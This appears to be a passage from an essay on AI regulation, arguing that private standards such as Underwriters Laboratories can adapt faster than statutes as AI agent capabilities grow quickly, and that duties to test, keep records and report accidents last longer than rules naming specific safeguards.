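Private standards may adapt faster than statutes. In 1894, insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment. Its standards were voluntary at first, but building codes later required certified products. Speed matters more for AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow more than 30,000-fold in the five years that can pass between revisions of an international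 standard. Trout's employer revises its own AI standard every quarter.

Duties to test models, keep records and report accidents should stay useful longer than a rule naming a particular safeguard, since they still make sense when the technology changes. But these duties mainly reveal dangers, so somebody would still need the power to make the company spend the $1 billion.
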